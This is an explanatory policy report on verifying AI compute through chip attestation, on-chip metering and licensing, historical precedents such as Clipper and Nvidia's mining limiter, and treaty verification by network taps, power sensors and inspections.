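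Attestation can still catch owners who would change software but not attack hardware, which may be most of them. If the owner is a state or a well-funded smuggler, a valid report from today's servers is only as trustworthy as the evidence that nobody has tampered with the machine. The report can't provide that evidence, but an inspector's seal or a camera might provide some of it.

### Dependence on one vendor

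Attestation can also stop working without any attack. In 2015 Intel began putting an earlier protected environment, SGX, in its consumer processors. The companies behind Ultra HD Blu-ray required it for playing their discs on PCs because they wanted assurance that the owner couldn't copy the film. Intel left SGX out of its desktop processors from 2021 onward but kept it in server chips.

People who bought a new PC found that licensed software could no longer play Ultra HD discs they already owned. CyberLink, which makes one of the main software players, advised customers who wanted to keep playing them not to upgrade from an older compatible processor. Customers lost playback because the film companies had made it depend on a feature that Intel no longer wanted to supply, not because they had altered anything or failed a security check. The discs still worked in standalone Ultra HD Blu-ray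 players.

A data-centre operator would have a harder time finding a substitute. If a rule depended on Nvidia's attestation service and the company stopped supporting an older generation of GPUs, lawful owners could have working chips that they could no longer attest. The rule should therefore require the chipmaker to maintain the service for a fixed number of years and then hand over the certificates and lists a successor would need. Until a successor was ready, owners should be able to show their chips to an inspector instead.

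## Monitoring built into the chip

A signed report from one of today's AI chips shows which firmware the chip started with, but not how much work it did afterward. A regulator has to rely on cloud bills or on software the owner controls to find that out. Several research groups have proposed that the chip count its own calculations and sign the total. Some also want the chip to stop working when its owner has no licence to use it.

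### What a chip can do that host software can't

A counter in the GPU's circuits doesn't depend on the host's software, which the owner can change. If the GPU signs the count with a key the owner can't read, the owner can withhold the signed count but can't alter it.

On-chip monitoring could start with the H100's debugging counters, which also track power use and traffic to other chips. Ansari cites a 2024 report by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, that suggests adapting these counters for regulators. But firmware can access the counters, so they would need much better protection against a dishonest owner.

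A regulator also has to decide what the chip should count. O'Gara and colleagues list energy and clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work) as possible measures of use. Clock cycles are easy to count, but a busy chip and a nearly idle one can run through them at the same rate, so the count gives only an upper limit on how much work the chip did.

A regulator can learn little about a training run from one chip's count, even if the count is exact. An H100 running nonstop at its peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second would perform 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in that time would take at least 1,300 H100s, so the regulator must know which chips worked together before adding up their counts. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between accelerators, which could provide evidence of which ones an operator had connected. Encryption would also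 make model weights harder to steal.

A signed monthly total of compute use reveals about as much about the owner's business as a cloud bill does. Readings taken every few seconds would reveal the pattern of a developer's work, and they aren't needed to check whether a compute threshold has been crossed.

### Reporting and enforcement

If a chip only reports, people decide on any penalty and can check for mistakes first, whereas a chip that enforces a rule slows down or stops automatically.

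The best-developed enforcement proposal is offline licensing. The licence here is a short signed message that the chip reads, and has nothing to do with the paper licence an exporter needs. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes how it would work:

1. The regulator signs a licence that gives a particular chip an allowance of work.
2. When the chip starts, it verifies its firmware and looks in its permanent memory for a valid licence that it hasn't used yet.
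3. It checks the regulator's signature, then runs normally while counting down the allowance.
4. When the allowance runs out, it looks for another licence. If there is none, it halts.

An owner could store several licences in advance, so the chip wouldn't need a constant connection to the regulator. A smuggled chip would work until its last licence ran out. The design only turns chips on or off and doesn't control what they are used for.

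The RAND report describes a milder version, in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance. An engineer could still find out what had gone wrong, but 10,000 such GPUs would provide only as much computing power for training a model as 100 normal ones.

O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as a commercial precedent. It requires customers to buy a licence to unlock some of a chip's features. This shows that chips can enforce licences on paying customers who have a contract with the manufacturer. It is weak evidence that the same approach would work on smugglers, who don't risk losing a contract and have more to gain from breaking the scheme.

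Under offline licensing, the regulator can shut chips down by not renewing their licences, without sending a shutdown command. "Kill switch" is therefore a fair name for it, even if its supporters dislike the term. Ansari expects many countries to reject an arrangement that lets one government do this to their data centres, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot switch off a nuclear plant remotely.

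Reporting is harder to separate from enforcement in a chip than in a law. The H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and O'Gara and colleagues call this kind of check an extreme form of throttling. A firmware update might later add a licence requirement to a chip sold as reporting-only. A buyer who wants assurance that the chip will stay reporting-only would therefore need to know who can sign updates and whether the owner can refuse them.

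### Three designs for a chip monitor

Ansari compares three ways to build metering into a chip.

| Design | Cost | Main strength | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of small licence-checking blocks | About 0.5% of an H100's transistors | Defeating a few blocks doesn't free the chip | No sealed boundary protects the blocks | Detailed circuit design; no manufactured chip |
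| One guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure (FlexHEG) | Extra processor and enclosure; unknown loss of speed | Engineers can concentrate the physical defences | A single point of failure | Needs research; high physical security could take several years |
| Existing performance counters | Lowest, because the counters are already there | Could be ready first | Weakest against a dishonest owner | Counters exist; a tamper-resistant version doesn't |

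James Petrie designed the first, which puts a block next to each of many circuits that the chip needs. Each block checks licences independently, and if its allowance reaches zero, the circuit it controls stops working properly. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take fewer than 400 million of the H100's 80 billion.

Ansari suspects, judging by smartcards and payment terminals, that the blocks are too small to include proper defences against physical attack. But even if those defences tripled the size of every block, the blocks would together take up only 1.5% of the chip. The extra power and design work may matter more than the extra area. A regulator who only wants reports would gain little from this design, because it is mainly an off-switch.

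*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. A sealed enclosure would hold the accelerator, its memory and a second, secure processor. Everything entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through this processor, which could count the work, encrypt the results or block a forbidden job. For example, it could cap the size of a training run or require a safety evaluation during a large one. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the chip would erase its secrets and permanently disable itself. The tamper sensors would have to be extremely reliable, because a false alarm would destroy a working accelerator.

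In Petrie and colleagues' design, the secure processor would send nothing out without the owner's permission, and owners could compile its firmware from public code. The system could even run in a data centre with no outside connection. This is much better for owners' privacy than closed firmware, though a government could still penalise owners who refused to share the results.

A new rule would need signatures from a set number of authorised parties. Suppose nine governments hold keys and an update needs seven signatures. No government could impose a rule alone, but any three could block one. If chips must also install an update every three months to keep working, as the report suggests they might, three governments could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Petrie and colleagues propose letting chips return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a limit on cluster size.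 Such a fallback seems essential if governments that distrust each other hold the keys.

They were also building a demonstration from ordinary parts for under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They didn't intend it to meet all their security requirements, so it can't show whether the enclosure would keep out a determined owner. It's also unclear how much a secure processor would slow a large training cluster, where chips exchange data constantly.

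Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic regulation, where providers cooperate, and enclosed processors for treaties. The counters would be most useful at cooperative companies that train on their own chips, since a cloud provider's billing records already track its customers' use. Signed counts would give the regulator better evidence than the developer's own spreadsheet.

### How soon it could work

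Ansari reports that Aarne, Fist and Withers at CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take about 4 more years to spread widely enough. A programme that started in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Better design tools might shorten development, but data centres would still have to replace their old chips.

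Governments may not be able to wait that long. A few companies make almost all advanced chips, so a handful of governments could require a monitor in them. Ansari roughly estimates that this leverage could weaken by about 2032 in a pessimistic case, or 2036 in an optimistic one.

Changing only the firmware would be quicker. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* aims for a design that companies could deploy within a year, ideally on chips they have already sold. But a firmware check is still exposed to the chip's physical weaknesses, and the RAND report recommends more research on mechanisms that would stay secure in an adversary's possession.

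O'Gara and colleagues, whose paper came out of a 2024 workshop of security, machine-learning and policy researchers, reach much the same conclusion. They describe uses beyond licensing, including privacy-preserving reports on training and evaluations that don't expose a model's weights. They also want mechanisms that suit different chips and networks. But they call research on hardware licensing "nascent" and say researchers still need to study how well throttling would resist attack.

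This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the field is small. Kulp led the RAND report and co-wrote the O'Gara paper. Petrie also co-wrote that paper, designed the off-switches and led the FlexHEG report. Aarne worked on both FlexHEG and the CNAS estimate. They know the subject well, but people who proposed these designs also wrote many of the assessments of them. An independent team should try to break a prototype before any government sets a deadline.

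### Clipper, the Management Engine and the mining limiter

In 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls. Two government agencies would each hold part of a key that investigators with legal authority could use to listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw that let users encrypt their calls while blocking the government's access. Few people bought Clipper products, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

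CSIS finds the parallels between Clipper and the Chip Security Act "striking" and notes that European and Asian companies marketed alternatives to Clipper on privacy grounds. The comparison is a fair warning about trust. But a compute counter would tell the government only how much computation a chip had done, whereas Clipper gave it a way to hear private conversations. The government also kept Clipper's encryption method secret, which made it harder for outsiders to check. FlexHEG would avoid that mistake by making its code public.

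Intel's Management Engine works more like a chip monitor. It is a small separate computer that Intel builds into its chipsets, with closed firmware that can run even when the main operating system isn't running. Companies can use it to repair employees' PCs remotely. In 2017 Intel disclosed a serious, years-old flaw in this remote-management feature, and later that year several more in the engine itself. Intel wrote patches, but many owners had to wait for their computer's manufacturer to pass them on.

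In 2020 the security firm Positive Technologies reported a flaw in the engine's start-up code on most Intel chipsets from the previous five years. That code was in read-only memory, so Intel could make the flaw harder to exploit but couldn't remove it from chips it had already sold. Engineers put a root of trust in read-only memory so that attackers can't change it, but this also prevents anyone from repairing it.

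Researchers at the same firm had earlier found an undocumented setting that turned off most of the engine. Intel confirmed that the setting helped computer makers meet the requirements of a US government programme. Ordinary customers had no supported way to do the same. A foreign buyer of monitored AI chips might reasonably ask whether American agencies would get a similar exemption.

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what its customers' GPUs can do. In 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers, so it added a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. Nvidia said the chip, its firmware and the driver worked together to stop users from removing the limiter. The next month it accidentally released a test driver without the limit. Miners recovered more of the lost speed over the following year, and in May 2022 the mining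 company NiceHash announced a full bypass for most of the cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia soon released drivers without the limiter.

The limiter combined workload classification with throttling, making it the closest thing to a real trial of on-chip enforcement. It lasted about 15 months before the full bypass, against opponents who had plenty of money to gain but no state laboratories. A sealed guarantee processor should do much better. Even so, a chipmaker can undo its own restriction without any attack, as Nvidia did with its accidental release, so a regulator would need a say in how the chipmaker tests and approves updates.

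The limiter also served Nvidia's commercial interests by keeping gamers and miners in separate markets. O'Gara and colleagues see this kind of separation as a reason for chipmakers to adopt hardware checks. Chip buyers may worry about it, since a company could also use a legally required licensing system to charge for features.

### The backdoor dispute

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. CSIS reports that the regulator cited claims by US experts that the chips could track users' locations or be disabled remotely. A few weeks earlier, the Trump administration had reversed a restriction on selling H20s to China.

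Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Reber argued that such features would help hackers, and cited the Clipper chip as an example of what goes wrong. He didn't count optional software features under the user's control as backdoors. Supporters of chip monitoring reply that a documented function that reports one narrow fact isn't a backdoor either.

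The Chinese accusation has the weakest support. An expert's claim that a chip could track its location doesn't show that Nvidia made it do so, and there seems to be no public evidence that H20s contained a tracker or a kill switch. But Nvidia's denial is hard to check, because most of the firmware is closed.

Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia privately called tracking feasible, which is consistent with the company's denial that it has a tracker. *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* (קאהאן, 2026) says in its summary that Nvidia can track its chips, but its main text reports that Nvidia could install a system to do so.

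Reber's claim that built-in controls create vulnerabilities is well supported for kill switches, since anyone who took over the licensing system could stop many data centres at once. The claim is much less convincing for signed reports, because Nvidia already builds signing keys into its chips and sells attestation as a security feature. A new report would add some code that attackers could target, but nobody could use the report by itself to stop the chip.

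The supporters are right to reject the word "backdoor", which normally means a hidden or unauthorised way in. It is harder for them to show that the function will stay narrow. According to CSIS, the 2025 version of the Chip Security Act would have followed location checks with a study of further features, including throttling, which the government could then have made compulsory. That version also barred features that disabled a chip without due process, but a foreign buyer might find this less reassuring than a chip that couldn't throttle at all.

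Nvidia's position has since changed. In November 2026 it made its location tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds, so the tool no longer fits the distinction that Reber drew. But because the tool is software on the host, Nvidia can still say that its chips have no kill switch. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery, and that it has created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both the chief executive and the board.

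Washington is now pressing Nvidia in the opposite direction from Beijing. On 3 December, senators from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips smuggled to China and sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The same chip can hardly satisfy both American lawmakers who want tracking and Chinese officials who object to it.

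### Whom to trust, and how owners could escape

An ordinary on-chip monitor requires everyone to trust the chipmaker and whoever signs the licences. FlexHEG would spread that trust over several governments and let anyone read the code, but public code doesn't prove that a factory built the chip to match it. Ansari considers state backdoors inserted during design or manufacturing a more serious threat than state attacks on finished chips, because a backdoor could affect a whole production run, while opening thousands of chips one at a time is impractical. Rival governments would therefore also need to watch the factories, and Petrie and colleagues suggest random inspections.

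For now, the easiest way to escape an on-chip monitor is to use a chip that doesn't have one. Monitors built into new chips won't cover the hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates are already in China. A firmware update could add monitoring to some existing chips, but a smuggler wouldn't install it. Old chips will matter less as faster ones replace them, but a rule that starts with new chips would give people a reason to hoard the old ones.

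Chips from other makers are a more lasting gap. US law can't require Huawei to install an American monitor, and CSIS says Beijing has used export controls to justify investing heavily in two other Chinese chip companies, Biren and Moore Threads. A treaty could require all of them to adopt a common design. Even among American companies, a mechanism designed for Nvidia's GPUs might not suit AMD's chips.

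### Lawful users and flaws that last

Reporting should shut out few lawful users. Some data centres have no internet connection for security reasons, but their chips could still sign a total for staff to carry out on paper or a disk. Licensing is riskier for all users, because a late renewal or a mistake in the regulator's records would stop useful work. Buyers of second-hand chips would also depend on the regulator to transfer the licences. Stored licences would help with short delays, but smugglers could stockpile them too.

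A chip may stay in use for years after its design is fixed, so a weakness in its cryptography can be a serious problem. Petrie's small blocks would store the regulator's public keys in permanent memory. Anyone who stole the matching private keys could issue valid licences for every chip of that design, and the regulator couldn't replace the keys in chips already sold. If the regulator lost the private keys instead, honest owners would eventually run out of licences. A design could include a limited number of spare keys, stored separately. Ansari lists quantum computers as a long-term threat to the signatures, and points out that replacing a cryptographic method built into hardware can mean replacing the hardware.

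If a reporting system fails like this, regulators lose a source of evidence but the chips keep working. If a licensing system fails, it could leave chips unrestricted or shut down a country's data centres. That is a strong reason to start with reporting and leave enforcement to courts and export officials, at least until a licensing design has survived serious attempts to break it.

### Would buyers go elsewhere?

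CSIS warns that customers who distrust American monitoring may turn to suppliers that seem more neutral, perhaps in Europe or Israel. It compares this to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they worried that the US could control it through embedded software. They were also concerned about cost and independence, so the case doesn't show how many buyers a chip monitor alone would drive away.

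Sales to China don't settle the question either. In July 2026, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, despite US export approvals (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Fear of backdoors may have contributed to the low sales, but so may licence conditions or pressure to buy Chinese chips.

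New suppliers may be slow to appear, since designing a leading chip costs more than $500 million before manufacturing. Even so, governments that want buyers to accept a monitor should let them inspect its firmware and refuse updates that give it new powers. Buyers could probably be persuaded to accept a reporting function on those terms, but it would be much harder to persuade a country to accept a remote off-switch unless it held one of the keys.

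## Combining monitoring points when the parties distrust each other

Most monitors work only if both sides trust the same company or government. China has little reason to trust Nvidia's keys, and American officials wouldn't trust Huawei's assurances either. Rivals need several checks that fail in different ways, and the right combination depends on who is likely to cheat.

### Matching the monitor to the cheat

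Ansari distinguishes three tiers of cheat. Companies trying to save money mostly attack software, and the signed firmware and start-up checks on chips like the H100 can in principle counter these attacks. Well-funded groups outside government can also physically attack a few chips, using equipment that anyone can buy. States can also alter a chip's circuits or, more worryingly, sabotage chips before they leave the factory.

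Ansari also rates each type of check in four political settings.

| Setting | Checks that fit best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation by companies | Cloud records, attestation, a firm's own limits on customers | Nobody can make firms change their chips or coordinate with rivals |
| Domestic regulation | Cloud records, customer identity checks, workload classification, attestation | Stops at the border and covers privately owned chips poorly |
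| Deal between two states | Location checks, attestation, controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment | Each side fears giving the other control over its data centres |
| Treaty with an inspection body | On-chip metering, proof of how a model was trained, sealed processors, site inspections | Apart from inspections, most of it needs years of research |

These ratings are one author's judgement of the literature, but the pattern is convincing. Most checks that need little trust in the operator have not been fully built. Site inspection is the main exception, since it suits a treaty and is ready now.

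### Why tampering only has to show

Ansari thinks the right standard for a treaty is a tamper-evident monitor, which its owner can't alter without leaving a trace, rather than a tamper-proof one, which its owner can't alter at all. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works in much the same way. It keeps accounts of declared nuclear material, visits sites and monitors them remotely, but it can't physically stop a government from breaking the rules.

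The equivalent in a data centre would be to seal the monitoring devices in enclosures, watch them with cameras, and have inspectors open a random sample. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that inspectors could check a building's design for hidden rooms during construction, as the IAEA does. These measures are easier than building an enclosure that no state can defeat, and a faulty sensor wouldn't destroy a working accelerator.

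This arrangement requires regular access for inspectors. A treaty would also have to treat a refused visit as a violation, or a guilty state could keep the inspectors out. Inspections could still come too late, because a large training run may take only a month. An inspector who found a broken seal a year later could prove that something had happened, but the model would already exist, and nobody could verify that its owner had deleted every copy.

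AI chips are also harder to find than nuclear material, which gives off radiation that border guards can detect. Even the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

### Devices outside the chip

A separate device can gather evidence without relying on the chip's firmware or the owner's software. Operators could add such devices to chips they already have, and the devices could come from a supplier the verifier trusts. The main candidates are network taps and power sensors, backed up by re-running some of the declared work.

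A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world.

1. The gateway computes fingerprints of the data entering and leaving, and sends the verifier only those.
2. The operator keeps the data.
3. The verifier later picks some fingerprints at random.
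4. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work without showing it to the verifier.

If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the data centre handled.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. This matters because a survey that Cankaya and colleagues cite found no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture that would be good enough against a highly capable adversary. A simple optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only fingerprints are leaving. The two sides jointly generate any random numbers the gateway needs.

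The gateway is still only a design, though a demonstration might take a small team of engineers no more than a few months. It would make the results of a secret training run harder to send out through the cables, but it wouldn't stop the run itself, and someone would still have to guard the building to keep the results from leaving another way.

Power sensors give more direct evidence of what a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among that work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Two earlier studies that trained classifiers on both permitted and forbidden work reported 97% and 98% accuracy, but one classifier's detection rate fell to 43%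 against a disguise it hadn't been trained on.

Kimpson's test was small, with a single GPU running a model of 168 million parameters, and it didn't include an operator who adapted to the detector. Its rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour across 10,000 GPUs, although that rate is based on a single alarm. The detector also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. Constant alarms will usually reveal a recording that leaves out something lawful, but if the operator corrupts the recording, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely.

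Power readings are much less informative about how much work a chip did. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on Nvidia A100s to calculate how much hidden work even a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. The upper limit in the worst case was 1.16 times the machine's capacity for the kind of arithmetic the operator had declared, and they showed that an operator could hide at least 0.41 times that capacity. The operator controls most of what makes the energy per calculation vary. With extra checks, including re-running the declared work, the upper limit fell to 0.059 times capacity in the most restricted case.

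At peak speed, 10,000 H100s could perform about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If the same ratios applied to them, a ratio of 0.41 would leave room for three hidden runs of 10^25 FLOP each, while 0.059 would leave room for less than half of one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes small trusted clusters for re-running work, where the verifier supplies and guards the chips and the operator controls what information leaves. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order", because an operator would have to put some of its most valuable code and data on a machine its rival had built.

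### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the verifier's job into four claims:

- The declared work happened as described.
- That work followed the rules.
- Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a large hidden stock of AI chips.

It then describes six layers of checks, three technical and three that depend mainly on people.

| Layer | What it mainly checks | What it demands of the host | Readiness |
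|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Which code and data produced a result | Secure chips, possibly replacing existing ones | Basic features exist but are probably not robust enough |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips matches the declared work | Devices on internal cables, and access to unencrypted data or its keys | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
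| Power and other sensors, plus re-running | Whether the declared work is real and accounts for the total | Sensors near the chips and samples of code and data | Needs research and trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | All four claims | Staff who can see declarations and meet inspectors privately | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | All four claims | Access to employees, within an agreed scope | Could start soon |
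| National intelligence | All four claims | No cooperation | Already in use, with uncertain results |

A full technical layer is supposed to cover all four claims, but its devices can't do so alone. A sensor in one data centre gives no information about data centres the verifier hasn't found, so the technical layers also need a way to track chips from the factory onward.

The layers that rely on people are less precise but cover more. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini. Keeping that many people quiet would be hard. But a state could use a smaller, carefully vetted team, and automation may reduce the number of people who need to know.

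A party that cheats will falsify whichever claim the verifier checks least well, so five good ways to watch known data centres don't make up for having no way to find hidden ones.

### The arithmetic of independent checks

Several checks on the same claim can be much better than one. Suppose one check misses 30% of violations and another misses 20%.

- If they fail independently, both miss 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, or 6%.
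- If everything that fools the second also fools the first, both miss 20%, and the first check has added nothing.

If the two checks share a vendor, a key or an update channel, their combined miss rate rises towards 20%, or beyond it. For example, if both checks depend on one vendor's signing key, and there is a 10% chance that the operator has stolen it and can forge both reports, the combined miss rate is 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.06) = 0.154, or about 15%. A third check that uses the same key could not bring this below 10%, however good it was. A shared update channel is just as dangerous, because one bad update could disable every monitor at once.

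Nvidia's location tool and its chip attestation, for example, both depend on trusting Nvidia, which writes the software for the first and certifies the keys for the second. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes its six layers as "largely independent". That is plausible for a whistleblower and a power meter, but less so for taps and sensors, which might share cameras, enclosures and a trusted cluster.

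The 6% figure also assumes that the verifier responds when either check raises an alarm. If it waited for both, it would miss 44% of violations (1 − 0.70 × 0.80). But responding to either alarm produces more false alarms. Two independent checks that each wrongly flag 5% of honest operators would together flag almost 10%. A reasonable compromise is to let either alarm start an inquiry but require stronger evidence before anyone imposes a penalty.

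### Limits on the monitor

A monitoring device in a rival's data centre could also be used for spying or sabotage. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a trade-off between transparency and security, because the information that proves a state's compliance may also make that state more vulnerable.

Open designs would help. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a root of trust, and Ansari reports that the FlexHEG team recommends them for its secure processor. Both sides could study the design, watch the devices being made and take apart a random sample to check that the devices match the design. They could publish how the monitor works while keeping secret which records the verifier will ask to see.

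Both sides should also have to sign updates, much as FlexHEG would require several governments to sign new rules. Since either side could then block an urgent repair, the agreement should say in advance what happens when a device has a known flaw. For instance, inspectors might replace it temporarily.

The safest output is a pass or fail, and the operator can enforce this by physically limiting how much data leaves the device. Human auditors may need to see more to follow up a suspicion, and the parties could agree on a fixed allowance of extra data for this. An AI auditor could examine secrets more freely because the parties could wipe its memory afterwards, but both parties would first have to trust it.

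In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the operator holds the data and the verifier holds only fingerprints, so a break-in at the verifier would reveal little. The agreement would also need to set a date for the operator to delete the data, late enough that the verifier can ask about a job first.

Even a good monitor will sometimes flag an honest operator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests responding to unclear evidence in stages, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation, and only later moving to more intrusive checks, a temporary pause or a partial penalty. Operators should also be able to appeal. For example, if a company's unusual cooling system caused a misleading power sensor reading, the company should be able to see the evidence and have someone other than the verifier review it by a fixed date. If the accusation was wrong, the company should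 be compensated for any pause.

### If nobody trusts the monitor

The parties may still reject every available monitor. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes two fallbacks. States could give each other full visibility into their chips' workloads, or they could power the chips down and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips stay off.

Full visibility would expose the code, model weights and customer data that the other methods try to protect. Powering down protects these secrets but makes the chips useless. At $2 per chip-hour, the owners of 100,000 idle chips would lose about $1.75 billion a year in rent and still have to pay for the chips.

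The parties wouldn't have to apply either fallback everywhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes powering down hardware only where other checks give too little assurance, and closing a whole site only as a last resort. Operators would have a strong reason to help develop better monitors, which would let them turn more chips back on. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras while engineers developed that technology.

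### The sceptics' case

Even powering down every known data centre would not stop a hidden one from running. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed international agreements and found that the proposals focus more on controlling known sites than on finding hidden ones. They expect that known sites can be controlled and that the search for hidden sites will be the first part of an agreement to fail.

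Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think many of the others are traceable too, but roughly a million might remain unaccounted for. Satellites can usually spot a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, by its large cooling equipment. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state was actively hiding it. But the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to spot smaller sites.

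Whether such a site could break a treaty depends on where the treaty sets its limit. The proposals that specify a ban put it anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, a hidden site would need roughly this long to reach different limits:

| Limit on training | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10 months | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 10 months |

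A ban at 10^27 FLOP therefore looks fairly safe from the smaller site, but a ban at 10^25 doesn't. However, Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To keep covering the same abilities, a limit of 10^27 would have to drop to 10^26 after about two years at the slowest rate, or seven months at the fastest.

Developers may also learn to train large models across many small sites. Ansari considers the strongest sceptical position to be Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would take an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, although it isn't clear that these methods can keep up with frontier training.

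Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, even though they assume that training across scattered sites will become practical. They conclude that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. But their plan needs states to cooperate, and Barnett warns that some may refuse to let inspectors into military sites or may stockpile chips before an agreement begins.

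The sceptics are probably right about a treaty that tries to ban fairly small training runs indefinitely, but their case is weaker against one that covers only the largest runs for a limited time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could track new chips from the few factories that make them. A state's hidden chips would then become outdated, and the state would have to keep the site that housed them secret, even though anyone who built or ran it might talk.
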